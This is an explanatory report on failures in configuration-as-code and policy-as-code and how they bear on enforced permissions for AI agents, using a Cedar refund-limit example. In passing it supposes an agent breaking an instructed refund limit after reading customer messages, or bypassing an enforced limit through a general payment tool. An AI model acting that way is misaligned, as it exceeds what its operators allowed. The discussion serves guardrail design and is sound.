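# Failure patterns in configuration-as-code and what they imply for formal AI guardrails

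## How rules kept as configuration are written, evaluated and applied

Configuration as code is the practice of keeping a computer system's settings in text files, which people store and review like source code and a program then reads and applies. These files can describe servers and networks or specify who may do what. Before the practice spread, administrators mostly logged in to machines and changed them by hand, which was slow and left little record of what they had changed or why.

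AI agents, language models that act through software tools, now take their permissions from configuration files. To send an email or delete a file, an agent issues a *tool call*, a request to run that operation. A *formal guardrail* is a rule that a program outside the model enforces on these calls by allowing them, blocking them or referring them to a person. In Amazon Web Services' instructions, for example, developers write an agent's refund limit in a file in the project directory and then deploy it. Researchers have counted the faults in older configuration files for years, and engineers have traced large outages to configuration data. Which of these failures should an organisation expect to recur in its agents' permissions?

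### Declarative files and infrastructure as code

Most configuration of this kind is declarative, so the author writes down the desired end state and the tool works out the steps. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* contrasts this with procedural languages, in which the author has to write the steps. The sample file in Red Hat's *How Ansible works* specifies that the latest version of a web server package is installed, the web server is running, and a home page is in place. If a machine already meets the first two conditions, Ansible only has to copy the page.

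*Infrastructure as code* means describing servers, networks and cloud services in files from which a tool builds or changes them. Four tools matter for the research: Puppet, Chef, Ansible and Terraform. With Puppet, a central server stores the declared state and an agent program carries it out on each machine. Puppet describes the job as getting systems into that state and keeping them there. Chef does similar work through files called recipes, written in a language based on Ruby, so authors can use full Ruby where the built-in vocabulary runs out. Ansible pushes small modules to the machines over a remote login, runs them and then removes them, so no program stays resident. Red Hat designs these modules to be idempotent "when possible", which means that a repeated run changes nothing that is already right. Terraform deals mainly with cloud services. According to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*,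 it compares the files with the existing infrastructure, plans what to create, update or destroy, and waits for approval before acting.

Because the settings are text, a team can keep them in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every revision with its author and date. Someone proposes a change, and a colleague compares the old and new lines before approving it. OpenGitOps, a group that publishes standards for this way of working, calls for declarative files with an unalterable history, and for software that automatically pulls those files, continually compares them with the running system, and corrects any differences. Puppet works roughly like this. A plain Terraform workflow makes the comparison only when somebody requests a plan, so a manual change can go unnoticed between plans.

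### Policy as code

*Policy as code* means writing rules about what is allowed as files that a program evaluates. This program, called the *policy engine*, takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. *An Empirical Study of Policy as Code Adoption, Purpose, and Maintenance* (Opdebeeck, Alfadel and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example for Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged applications ("containers") across many machines. At deployment, the engine refuses any application whose container images come from outside the organisation's own registry. Other policies apply earlier, to Terraform files before the infrastructure they describe exists, or later, in audits of what is already deployed. Applications also use policies while they run to decide who gets access to what, and agent permissions are policies of this kind.

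*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument for taking access rules out of the program with a to-do list application whose access check consists of four nested conditions in the code. A programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, and mistakes of this sort account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. An auditor has to read the application to learn who can see a list, and adding a user role requires edits in several places. With policy as code, one unchanging call to the policy engine replaces the four conditions. Somebody can still drop a "not", but a reviewer is more likely to notice it in a short file that contains only access rules.

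Open Policy Agent (OPA), which dates from 2016, is a general-purpose engine. It applies rules written in a language called Rego to any structured data, so the same engine can check a network plan or a login. Kyverno began as an engine for Kubernetes and uses YAML, the text format in which Kubernetes users already write their settings. It reached its host foundation's highest maturity level in March 2026, as announced in CNCF's *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026). Kyverno's *Introduction* defines policies as "configurations that manage other configurations or runtime behaviors". By that definition, a policy file is itself configuration and can go wrong in the same ways. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, handles only access decisions. Its designers kept it small so that decisions are fast and other programs can analyse the rules.

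### A refund policy and two requests

Take a customer-support agent in an online shop. The shop lets it read orders and give refunds, but no refund above 100 dollars. In Cedar the policy could look like this:

```
// Reading orders
permit (principal == Agent::"support", action == Action::"readOrder", resource);

// Giving refunds
permit (principal == Agent::"support", action == Action::"refund", resource);

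// The refund limit
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 };
```

Every rule has an effect (permit or forbid) and a scope, and may have conditions. Rules refer to four items that each request supplies: the principal (whoever makes the request), the action, the resource (the thing acted on) and the context (further facts, such as the amount).

Two conventions determine how the rules produce a decision. *Default deny* means refusing every request that no rule allows, whereas *default allow* means accepting every request that no rule prohibits. *Deny-overrides* means that one matching prohibition overrides all matching permissions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* combines default deny with deny-overrides for agent tools: refuse the request if a forbid rule matches, otherwise allow it if a permit rule matches, and refuse it if neither does.

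Suppose a customer wants 40 dollars back on order 1182 and the agent calls the refund tool. The engine receives the support agent as the principal, "refund" as the action, order 1182 as the resource, and 40 as the amount.

1. The refund limit covers this action, but its condition, 40 > 100, is false. No forbid matches.
2. The permit for reading orders names a different action. The permit for refunds matches principal and action, and it accepts any resource.
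3. One permit matches and no forbid does, so the engine returns "allow" and the refund goes through.

Now let the agent ask for 250 dollars on the same order, with everything else unchanged.

1. The refund limit covers the action, and 250 > 100 is true. A forbid matches.
2. The permit for refunds matches as well, since it has no condition on the amount. Under deny-overrides this makes no difference.
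3. The engine returns "deny", and the refund tool never runs.

If the agent had tried to cancel the order, no rule of either kind would have matched, and default deny would have blocked the attempt. Cedar has this default built in. In Rego, an author can set it with the line `default allow := false`.

Let P be the set of requests that match at least one permit and F the set that match at least one forbid. The allowed requests are those in P but not in F, written P \ F. Adding a permit therefore cannot shrink the allowed set, adding a forbid cannot enlarge it, and the order of the rules has no effect. AWS has proved that Cedar's authorizer follows these conventions and that its decisions do not depend on rule order. In one AWS example, a permit allows refunds under 500 dollars, and operators add an emergency forbid to stop all refunds without changing the permit.

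A forbid rule never grants permission, even when it contains an exception. If a shop's only rule were "forbid refunds unless the amount is 100 or less", its agent could not give any refunds.

### Instructions and enforced rules

The shop could instead have put "never refund more than 100 dollars" into the agent's written instructions. A good model would usually comply with such a clear instruction. But the model reads it alongside everything else in its context, including the customer's messages, and may then produce a tool call that breaks the limit. The forbid rule applies only to the request, which doesn't include the conversation, so nothing a customer types can change the decision on a refund of 250 dollars.

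The *harness* separates the two. It is the software around a model that loads its instructions, runs its tool calls and applies its permissions. Anthropic says that in its coding agent, Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries to do. The harness checks the rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and an ask rule sends the call to a person for confirmation. Anthropic describes the project file where developers write their standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". The University of Maryland course text *The Important Files of Claude Code* describes a prohibition in such a file as "a polite request the model almost always honors" and a deny rule as "physics".

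People confuse advisory instructions with enforced rules, perhaps because both live in the same repository and go through the same review. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) separates advisory instructions from permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation, all of which programs enforce. As a practitioner, Soldani judges confusion between these layers to be the most common cause of loss of control. Advisory instructions are still useful where a program can't check the condition. For example, "Refund only if the complaint seems genuine" is a sensible instruction, but no policy engine can check it, because an engine can use only the facts in the request, and these don't include whether the complaint is genuine.

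### From an intention to a log entry

The intention behind a rule may be incomplete before anyone writes the rule down. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were the most frequent complaint. The shop never decided whether its 100-dollar limit applied to each refund or to each order. The rule as written lets the agent refund 90 dollars three times on one order, because the engine decides each request separately and the context contains no running total. No tool would report an error here, because nobody wrote down the missing requirement.

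People can also make mistakes when they write an intention as a rule. The AWS page with the decision procedure describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its rule uses `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly 500 dollars. This mistake is harmless and errs towards refusal, but in a prohibition it would permit too much. If the shop had meant to forbid refunds of 100 dollars *or more*, its `> 100` would wrongly allow a refund of exactly 100 dollars. A rule can also assume the wrong unit. If the refund tool counts in cents, the shop's policy blocks everything above one dollar. Vatsa and colleagues point out that rules that are each reasonable can also combine to permit or deny requests in ways that no author intended.

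Review is supposed to catch this, but it depends on someone who knows what the rule is meant to do and reads it slowly. Vatsa and colleagues report that fewer than half of developers say they always verify AI-generated code before it ships. A tired reviewer can easily miss a wrong access rule because it looks much like a correct one and doesn't cause a crash.

Next, an automatic validator checks the rules against the *schema*, the declared list of entities, attributes and actions that rules may mention. If the shop's schema gives refund requests a whole-number `amount`, the validator rejects a rule that mentions `ammount` before it reaches any engine. The validator of Cutler and colleagues also warns about rules that can never apply. But a well-formed rule with the wrong number in it still passes, and the schema can also fail to capture what was intended. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues,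 a musician wants her band to be able to download her album. If the schema only gives each user a role, such as "band member", members of every band can download it, and no later check can detect the error. Proofs about policies have the same limit. Engineers produce them with an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied and, if so, gives an example. The proof compares the rules with a formal statement that somebody also had to write and may have got wrong.

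The approved file then has to reach the engines. OPA instances download packages of rules, and the sample settings in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* have them check for a new one every 10 to 20 seconds, so for a short while some engines apply the old refund limit and others the new one. Each instance enforces a package's rules as soon as it loads them, so under those settings a faulty file could reach every engine in under half a minute. The usual protection is a *staged rollout*, in which operators release the change to a small part of the system first and stop if it does harm. If an error occurs during delivery, a system can *fail open*, letting requests through, *fail closed*, refusing them, or *fail stale*, continuing with the last good configuration. OPA fails stale when the digital signature on a new package is invalid, keeping the old rules and reporting the problem. This is usually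 sensible, but if the new package lowered the refund limit and nobody reads the reports, the engines will keep applying the old, higher limit.

When an agent calls a tool, the policy engine only decides whether to allow the call. Open Policy Agent explicitly separates decision from enforcement, so the surrounding software must request a decision, describe the call accurately and enforce the decision. If a shop limits its refund tool but also gives the agent a general payment tool, the agent can bypass the limit. If the harness passes the wrong amount, the engine applies the rule correctly to that wrong amount. If the amount is missing, the call can be refused or permitted, depending on the policy language and how the author wrote the rule.

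According to Open Policy Agent, an OPA decision log records the name of the decision, the input, the result and the revision of the rules in force. That revision can be a Git commit, so an auditor can trace a refused refund to the exact rule text that caused the refusal, and then to whoever approved that text. Logging can also fail, and the sample report in Open Policy Agent's *Status* shows a failed upload and two lost decision records. For Claude Code, Soldani treats the export of permission decisions as something an organisation has to enable, and an organisation that has not enabled it cannot answer an auditor.

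### Smells, defects and drift

Studies of configuration count different things, which affects how widely each figure applies. A *security smell* is a recurring coding pattern that suggests a security weakness without proving one. For example, if the shop's permit for refunds named no principal, any caller could give refunds, though this may be harmless where only the support agent can reach the engine. A *defect* is a fault in a file or tool that makes it behave other than intended. With `<` in place of `>`, the refund limit would block the 40-dollar refund and allow the 250-dollar one. *Drift* is a difference that develops between what a file declares and what is in force. If a manager raises the limit to 300 dollars through a web console during the holiday rush and forgets to change it back, the file still shows 100.

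A scanner can detect smells from the configuration text alone. Identifying a defect also requires some statement of what the author intended, and detecting drift requires comparing the text with the running system. Smells are therefore easy to count across thousands of public files, but a smell count by itself doesn't establish how many of the systems those files configure could have been attacked.

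## Security smells in Puppet, Ansible and Chef scripts

The earliest work on security smells in infrastructure code dealt with Puppet. In *The Seven Sins*, Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019) scanned 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories and counted 21,201 smells, including 1,326 passwords written directly into a file. Researchers have since repeated the count for other languages and checked how often the scanner was right. These checks reduce the original figures, but the size of the reduction depends on who judges the warnings.

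### Seven smells from 1,726 scripts

Rahman compiled the list of smells by reading 1,726 scripts, marking snippets that looked like security weaknesses, giving each a provisional label and merging labels that belonged together. For example, the snippets `'user' => 'admin'` and `username: 'root'` both got the label "hard-coded user name", which became part of the wider category "hard-coded secret". Each category also had to match an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Two outside raters independently matched all seven smells to the same entries. They checked only the matching, so they could not have caught a smell that Rahman missed while reading.

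Rahman and Williams (2020), in *A Different Kind of Smell*, break the count down by smell for a later collection of 10,774 Puppet scripts:

| Smell | Pattern in the script | Possible consequence | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secret | A user name, password or private key stands in the file | Anyone who can read the file may be able to log in | 14,444 |
| HTTP without TLS | An address starts with `http:`, so the connection has no encryption | An attacker on the network can read or alter the traffic | 1,478 |
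| Suspicious comment | A comment contains a word such as "TODO" or "FIXME", or a bug number | The comment points an attacker to a weakness | 1,063 |
| Unrestricted address binding | A server listens on 0.0.0.0 | Any network can try to connect | 302 |
| Weak cryptography | The script uses the outdated algorithms MD5 or SHA-1 | An attacker can crack the protection more easily | 225 |
| Empty password | The password has length zero | An attacker guesses it at once | 157 |
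| Administrator by default | The default user is an administrator | Whoever takes over the account gets more rights than the job needs | 87 |

In Puppet, three of them could look like this:

```
# Administrator by default
$db_user = 'admin'

# Hard-coded secret
$db_password = 'winter2019'

# Unrestricted address binding
$bind_host = '0.0.0.0'
```

User names count as secrets under these definitions, so the `admin` line is also a hard-coded secret. Including user names inflates the largest category, and practitioners later objected to it.

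### How the linter works

To count smells in thousands of files, Rahman and colleagues wrote a *linter*, a program that checks code without running it. The linter, SLIC, has two parts. A parser splits a script into tokens and records the type, name and value of each. A rule engine then tests every token against a short logical rule for each smell. In the sister tool for Ansible, SLAC, the rule for a hard-coded secret is

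isKey(k) ∧ length(k.value) > 0 ∧ (isUser(k) ∨ isPassword(k) ∨ isPrivateKey(k))

where k is a setting with a name and a value. The function isPassword is true if the name contains "pwd", "pass" or "password". Take the line `db_password: winter2019`. It is a setting, its value has ten characters, and its name contains "password", so the linter reports a smell. If the value were empty, the length would be zero and the rule for empty passwords would apply instead. The result doesn't depend on whether the account exists or whether the file configures a throwaway test machine.

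Of the 14,444 hard-coded secrets in the table, 68.6% are keys, 22.9% user names and only 8.5% passwords. Passwords also make up only about 6% of the headline figure of 21,201.

Rahman and colleagues report that hard-coded secrets had a median lifetime of 20 months and a maximum of 98 months. The exposure can last longer because Git keeps old revisions. After somebody deletes the line containing a password, the password remains readable in the history, and an attacker can use it until somebody changes the password itself.

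### What developers answered

Rahman and colleagues also posted bug reports for 1,000 randomly chosen smells, but the published accounts of the replies differ. Rahman's page gives 212 responses, with 148 smells accepted for fixing (70%), while the conference's page for *The Seven Sins* (2019) gives 104 responses and 67 acceptances (64%). Either way, most reports got no answer, and the developers who did reply may have cared more about security than the rest.

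One Puppet developer was willing to accept a patch that changed a server's default listening address from 0.0.0.0 to 127.0.0.1, which only the machine itself can reach. Another rejected a warning about missing encryption, asking, "It's using http on localhost, what's the risk?" The objection is reasonable because localhost traffic never crosses a network.

### The replication on Ansible and Chef

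In *Security Smells in Infrastructure as Code Scripts*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019) repeated the work for Ansible and Chef, this time with two people reading the scripts separately. The two readers agreed only moderately at first. In the Ansible scripts, one found four smells and the other six; in the Chef scripts, one found seven and the other nine. After discussion, they settled on six for Ansible and eight for Chef.

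Two of these smells were new. "No integrity check" means a script downloads software without verifying a checksum or signature. "Missing default in case statement" means a script branches on a value but has no branch for unforeseen values. The second resembles a policy that doesn't specify what happens when no rule matches, a gap that default deny closes. Rahman and colleagues concede that their single reader may have overlooked both smells in the Puppet scripts.

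They then scanned 14,253 Ansible scripts and 36,070 Chef scripts and found 46,600 smells, including 7,849 hard-coded passwords. Hard-coded secrets were again the most common smell, making up 82% of the Ansible smells and 54% of the Chef smells. Depending on the collection, between 20.5% and 30.4% of scripts had at least one smell. For Puppet, Rahman and Williams report 29.3% and 32.9%. The similar rates suggest that the habit isn't specific to one language. But they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would provide, because the same group wrote all the rules and used much the same text patterns for each language.

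Of the 1,000 bug reports for Ansible and Chef, developers answered 94 and agreed with 65. One developer, who had downloaded a package over plain HTTP, said it was "just me being a bit sloppy". Those who disagreed mostly pointed to circumstances the linter could not detect. For example, a password was used only in an integration test, or an outside company ran the unencrypted download server.

### GLITCH and a common representation

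When each language has its own tool, the same rule is implemented several times, and the versions can become inconsistent. Each early linter also checked only for smells that people had noticed when reading scripts in its language. SLAC did not check Ansible scripts for the "admin by default" smell, so the Ansible count doesn't show whether the smell occurs there.

*GLITCH* (2022) presents a tool that avoids this by first translating a script into an *intermediate representation*, a common structure that does not depend on the original language. A password setting is `password => 'x'` in Puppet and `password: x` in Ansible, but after translation a single rule can check both. The first version covered nine security smells in Puppet, Ansible and Chef. In *Polyglot Code Smell Detection for Infrastructure as Code with GLITCH*, Saavedra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023) added Docker and Terraform,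 and nine design and style smells.

A shared representation makes counts from different languages easier to compare, but it doesn't fix bad detection rules. GLITCH took most of its rules from Rahman and colleagues and improved the text patterns. If a rule wrongly treats every user name as a secret, the error affects GLITCH's results in five languages.

### How often the Puppet linter is right

*Precision* is the share of a linter's warnings that are correct. The original Puppet study reported 99% for SLIC. Reis, Abreu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Practitioners’ Feedback to Improve a Security Linter* that this figure rests on 58 warnings. They retested SLIC on other projects. Two team members judged 502 warnings. The team also sent warnings to the code's owners and received clear verdicts on 298. They then built a revised linter, InfraSecure, and had 131 practitioners judge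 its output.

| Linter | Who judged | Warnings judged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | Raters in the original study | 58 | 99% |
| SLIC | Two researchers, smells in their natural proportions | 250 | 64% |
| SLIC | The same two, equal numbers of each smell | 252 | 55% |
| SLIC | Owners of the projects | 298 | 28% |
| InfraSecure | Practitioners, leaving out 34 "unsure" answers | 309 | 83% |

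Some of SLIC's errors are simple matching mistakes. It flagged `md5checksum = '07bd…'` as weak cryptography because of the letters "md5", although the line only records a file's checksum. It also reported a hard-coded secret in a line that set a user name to the operating system's name, and an unrestricted address in a firewall rule's description.

Mistakes like these don't explain the whole fall from 99% to 28%, because the original raters decided whether a pattern was present in the script, while the owners decided whether it was a problem in their project. The owners accepted only one of 73 warnings about unencrypted HTTP. Owners know things that outsiders don't, such as whether an account is live. They also have a reason to dismiss complaints about their own work, and Rahman and Williams attribute some of the refusals to a lack of security awareness. But Rahman and Williams also acknowledge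 that SLIC's precision can drop to 72%.

Applying the researchers' 64% to the 21,201 smells would leave about 13,600, and applying the owners' 28% would leave about 5,900. These are rough estimates rather than corrected counts, because neither sample came from exactly the scripts in the original count.

It is too generous to InfraSecure to compare its 83% with 28% and call the difference a threefold improvement, as Reis and colleagues do. The practitioners did not own the code, only 14 of them came from Puppet's online communities, and the sample contained different warnings. In a fairer test, the same two researchers judged both linters on the same 250 warnings. An early version of InfraSecure raised precision from 64% to 76%, while the number of correct warnings fell from 159 to 147.

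Most of the gain came from simple changes. InfraSecure checks only lines that assign a value, ignores well-known dummy values such as "changeme", and lets a team list addresses for which plain HTTP is acceptable. It also has separate rules for user names, passwords and keys, so a team can switch off the rule for user names. Nearly half of the secrets that SLIC reported in the new projects were user names.

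### What the linters miss

Linters also miss real smells. In *Control and Data Flow in Security Smell Detection for Infrastructure as Code* (2023), Opdebeeck, Zerouali and De Roover also tested three Ansible linters for *recall*, the share of true smells that a tool finds. Their own tool, GASEL, draws a graph of how values travel through a project. If one file sets `root_password` to a fixed string and another uses that variable to configure a database, GASEL follows the string between them, whereas SLAC and GLITCH examine each file separately.

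One of the researchers reviewed 390 reported smells and accepted 243 as real. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Smell | Real cases | SLAC | GLITCH | GASEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator by default | 64 | not covered | 100% / 67% | 98% / 81% |
| Unrestricted address | 47 | 82% / 85% | 83% / 83% | 77% / 77% |
| Weak cryptography | 44 | not covered | 86% / 70% | 98% / 95% |
| HTTP without TLS | 35 | 23% / 54% | 55% / 49% | 100% / 89% |
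| No integrity check | 27 | 75% / 44% | 50% / 33% | 96% / 93% |
| Empty password | 15 | 31% / 53% | 43% / 60% | 44% / 80% |
| Hard-coded secret | 11 | 33% / 82% | 56% / 82% | 45% / 91% |

All three tools have poor precision for hard-coded secrets, the most frequent smell in every count. SLAC scored 100% for this smell in its first Ansible evaluation, but that test contained only one hard-coded secret. The recall figures are probably too high, because the list of real cases could not include any smell that all three tools missed. Opdebeeck and colleagues also picked many files on which the tools disagreed, so an ordinary scan might give different rates.

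GASEL found 7,933 smells in the full collection of 972 Ansible repositories, even though it ignores user names and comments. The smells affected 49% of the repositories. More than half involved at least one variable between the fixed value and the task that used it, and a third spanned multiple files. The older counts therefore include many false alarms and miss real smells that a file-by-file search cannot detect. The smells were unevenly spread, with a median of four per affected repository and 802 in one.

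### From a smell to a vulnerability

Even a correct warning doesn't establish that anyone could break in. *IntelliSA* (2026), which describes a newer detector for these smells, reserves the word *vulnerability* for flaws an attacker can exploit. A hard-coded password matters only if some system accepts it at login, and Rahman and Williams state that their analysis does not trace this. A database that listens on 0.0.0.0 may expose its data, but a mail server has to listen there to receive mail. Rahman and colleagues answer that even a harmless password in test code sets a bad example, because a less experienced programmer may copy the habit into a live system. That is plausible, but their counts don't measure how often it happens.

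Rahman and Sharma's *Lessons from Research to Practice on Writing Better Quality Puppet Scripts* lists properties associated with defects in scripts, including hard-coded strings, SSH keys (login keys for remote machines) and the number of lines. A long script that sets up many user accounts will tend to contain more credentials, go through more edits and collect more bugs, whether or not the credentials cause any of them. Moving its passwords to a secure store would be good practice, but there is no reason to expect that to reduce bugs. To show that smells cause defects, researchers would have to compare scripts of similar size and purpose, or follow the same scripts before and after somebody removes the smells.

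The same caution applies to counts of "vulnerable" files. Reis and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which classed 22% of Terraform templates and 42% of Amazon CloudFormation templates as vulnerable. Whether an attacker can reach anything through a template depends on where and how somebody deploys it.

There is better evidence that smells persist. *Security smells in infrastructure as code* (War, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025) extended the list beyond the original seven and found that smells in GitHub projects still survive for long periods. Public linters had existed for six years by then. If developers distrust a tool because most of its warnings are false, they are likely to ignore the correct ones too.

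Agent permissions can contain the same smells, such as an access key pasted into a tool's settings or an agent that runs as administrator by default. Coding agents' instruction files also have their own smells. A policy linter would have the same trouble with context as SLIC. Both permits in the online shop's refund policy accept any resource, so a rule against unrestricted resources would flag them, even though the shop wants its agent to handle every order.

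## Defects and drift in infrastructure code

A linter can only report lines that look risky. Researchers have studied what goes wrong in infrastructure code by reading the changes developers made to repair it. Most often, these repairs correct a wrong value, such as an address, a port or a file path. Drift is harder to study this way because the running system can stop matching the file even when the file has no mistakes.

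### Eight kinds of defect

In *Gang of Eight* (2020), Rahman, Farhana and colleagues started with 7,808 commits (saved changes) to Puppet scripts in 61 repositories of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. They kept the 1,448 whose messages described fixing an error and added any linked bug reports. Two of the researchers then separately sorted these texts into categories they devised themselves. One arrived at eight and the other at ten. They agreed that the two extra categories, hard-coded values and network settings, belonged under "configuration data".

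The researchers wrote a program called ACID to count the categories in more projects. It classifies a commit mainly by the words in its message. The message must contain a word such as "fix" or "bug", and a word that depends on it grammatically must match a category. "Fix dependencies and various typos" therefore counts as both a dependency defect and a syntax defect. For some categories, ACID also checks which lines changed. The researchers ran it on 80,415 commits from 291 repositories on GitHub and at Mozilla, OpenStack and Wikimedia.

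The table gives the share of commits that repaired each kind of defect, as a range across the collections. The last column comes from a replication on newer tools in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025).

| Defect | Example | Puppet, 2020 | Newer tools, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration data | A server's address is wrong, so a deployment fails | 3.8–11.5% | 10.1–12.1% |
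| Syntax | A variable has the wrong type | 1.7–2.8% | 2.2–3.3% |
| Service | A database service stops unexpectedly | 1.4–3.0% | 2.5–6.3% |
| Dependency | The script names the wrong package, so an installation fails | 1.3–2.4% | 3.2–9.8% |
| Documentation | A comment gives the wrong format for a policy setting | 0.8–1.7% | 4.5–6.5% |
| Security | Passwords appear in a log | 0.1–0.5% | 0.4–0.6% |
| Conditional | A status check returns 0 whether the command succeeds or fails | 0.04–0.3% | 2.2–6.0% |
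| Idempotency | Every run appends another copy of the same text | 0.01–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Any of the eight | | 10.9–18.7% | 16.1–18.1% |

In the Puppet collections, between 44% and 49% of scripts changed in at least one defect-related commit. Network settings accounted for 75% to 88% of the configuration data defects. Rahman, Elder and colleagues, from the same group, found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Categorizing Defects in Infrastructure as Code*. They had 89 people sort Puppet commits with a scheme designed for other kinds of software. The largest category was "assignment", which covers corrections of a few lines, including fixes for syntax and configuration errors. It was more common in the Puppet scripts than in 26 other software systems.

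The counts for the rarer categories are less reliable because they depend on how developers word their commit messages. ACID detects an idempotency defect only if the message contains the letters "idempot", so it would miss "Fix Docker restarting on every run". It detects security defects through words such as "password" and "vulnerability". That may partly explain why at most 0.5% of commits count as security repairs, although linters flag smells in a fifth to a third of scripts. Developers may also leave most of those smells unfixed. Tested against 132 messages that student volunteers had classified by hand, ACID averaged 84% precision and 96% recall, but these messages included only three idempotency defects and one security defect.

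Commit counts also leave out unnoticed defects and give trivial and serious repairs the same weight. Rahman, Elder and colleagues report that in January 2017 a faulty script erased the home directories of about 270 users at Wikimedia. Its repair would count as one commit, the same as fixing a spelling mistake.

Practitioners' impressions differ from the commit counts. Rahman, Farhana and colleagues sent a survey to 750 developers and got 66 responses. Idempotency had the highest agreement of any defect category, at 79%, even though it was among the rarest in the commits. One respondent called idempotency and conditional defects the "two key ones", while another had never run into an idempotency defect in Puppet. The response rate was too low to show which experience is more typical.

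### The replication on newer tools

Puppet has its own declarative language. Oliveira and colleagues examined whether the categories also fit Terraform and two tools, Pulumi and AWS CDK, that let developers describe infrastructure in general-purpose programming languages such as Python. They read 3,364 defect-related commits from 285 open-source projects, then ran a revised ACID on 447 open-source repositories and 94 private ones from the e-commerce company VTEX and the Brazilian bank Nubank.

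The replication found the same eight categories, and configuration data was again the most common in the automated count. On average, 16.8% of commits were defect-related, compared with 15.3% in the original study. The original study covered only public code, but the replication found similar rates in company and public repositories.

The agreement on categories is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two people who did the sorting knew the original list and had to fit some of their own labels into it. One had separate categories for type errors and concurrency errors, which they moved into syntax and configuration data. Their main addition was to divide service defects into misplaced resources and infrastructure that looks correct but fails once it is running. For example, servers can restart repeatedly because a health check begins before they finish starting up.

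The hand and automated classifications also differ. In the hand classification, syntax defects were the most common, with 933, followed by configuration with 895 and dependency with 613. Only 50 of the 3,364 commits (1.5%) had a conditional defect, yet ACID found conditional defects in 6.0% of all commits in the open-source collection, a third of those it marked as defective. The revised program also matched between 8% and 16% of commits to two categories, compared with less than 2% in the original study. Its word list for dependency defects now includes "version", "path" and "update", which occur in messages about many other things. The program could therefore have caused the apparent rise in dependency defects. The finding on configuration data is more reliable, since that category ranks first or second under every method.

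Faulty access settings also count as configuration data defects. ACID's word list for credentials includes "role", "policy" and "IAM", the usual abbreviation for a cloud provider's permission system. Credential defects made up 30% to 43% of the configuration data defects in the replication. The word matching is crude, but defects in this category, the closest to agent permissions, are clearly not rare.

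### Bugs in Ansible, Puppet and Chef packages

In *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program* (2024), Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues read full bug reports together with their fixes, because commit messages are short and often omit a fault's symptoms. They collected 24,807 closed issues from the public package registries of Ansible, Puppet and Chef and randomly sampled 360 bugs, 120 for each tool. Two researchers classified every bug separately and discussed their differences, and a third checked the result.

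Of the 360 bugs in the sample, 148 were in the high-level files that describe the desired state. The other 212 were in *configuration units*, modules written in an ordinary programming language that read the system's state and change it to match those files.

| Symptom | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External failure | 132 (37%) | Ansible sends the wrong type of web request and a server rejects it |
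| Misconfiguration | 98 (27%) | The run succeeds, but every local user can read a database password |
| Crash | 89 (25%) | An unexpected version number stops Puppet |
| Idempotency issue | 23 (6%) | A second run restarts a container for no reason |
| Misleading report | 13 (4%) | Ansible reports no change after ten new servers have started |
| Performance issue | 5 (1%) | A module uses more and more memory and hangs |

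Misconfigurations are the most worrying of these, because the tool reports success. In the password example, a Puppet package set the permissions of a Redis database's settings file to 0644 instead of 0640, which let anyone on the machine read it. Most users discovered such bugs only when a service failed or behaved oddly, and a file that too many people can read causes no such failure. The high-level files accounted for 62% of the misconfigurations but only 41% of all the bugs.

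The most common causes were wrong or missing operations on the system (24%) and incompatible versions or operating systems (23%). In another 14%, the code ran the right operation but misread the result. The high-level files also had 17 bugs from incorrect hard-coded values and 14 from steps that were not ordered correctly.

In 188 cases (52%), triggering the bug required both the right input and a system already in a particular state. For 119 of these, running the package could not produce that state. For example, one Ansible module failed only on database servers with a certain extension, which the module could not install. About a quarter of all the bugs appeared only on some of the operating systems or versions that the package supported. A test on a freshly installed machine can easily miss faults like these.

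Drosos and colleagues took 54 bugs whose fixes had left the tests unchanged and ran the project's existing tests on the code as it stood just before each fix. All the tests passed, which is less surprising given how the bugs were selected than it would be for a random sample. But across all 360 bugs, they estimated that the developers' tests had missed at least 247. Most fixes were small, with a median of eight changed lines, and 72% changed a single file.

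The sample contains only bugs that people reported publicly and then fixed, so it probably under-represents silent misconfigurations. It also doesn't include Terraform.

### Running the same file twice

Ansible's modules are meant to be *idempotent*, which means that a second run changes nothing more. Formally, let f(s) be the state of a system after a configuration file is run on it in state s. The file is idempotent if f(f(s)) = f(s) for every s.

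Rahman, Farhana and colleagues take their example from a Puppet user whose script appended a new piece of text at every run. The same mistake in Ansible could look like this:

```
- name: Record the database address
  ansible.builtin.shell: echo "10.0.0.5 db.internal" >> /etc/hosts
```

The `>>` adds the line without checking whether it is already there, so after three runs the file contains three copies. This version checks first:

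```
- name: Record the database address
  ansible.builtin.lineinfile:
    path: /etc/hosts
    line: "10.0.0.5 db.internal"
```

The first run adds the line and later runs change nothing, so the task is idempotent, but it can still leave the system in the wrong state. Suppose the database moves to 10.0.0.6 and somebody updates the address in the task. Ansible then adds the new line but leaves the old one, because nothing in the task declares that the old line should be removed. The server may keep using the old address.

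Some idempotency failures do little harm, such as adding extra copies of a line to a text file, but others disrupt running services. In one case from Drosos and colleagues, a wrong condition made a Puppet package rewrite Docker's settings and restart Docker on every run. In another, a change in Python's package installer made Puppet's check for an installed package always fail, so Puppet reinstalled the package on every run even though nobody had edited the Puppet file.

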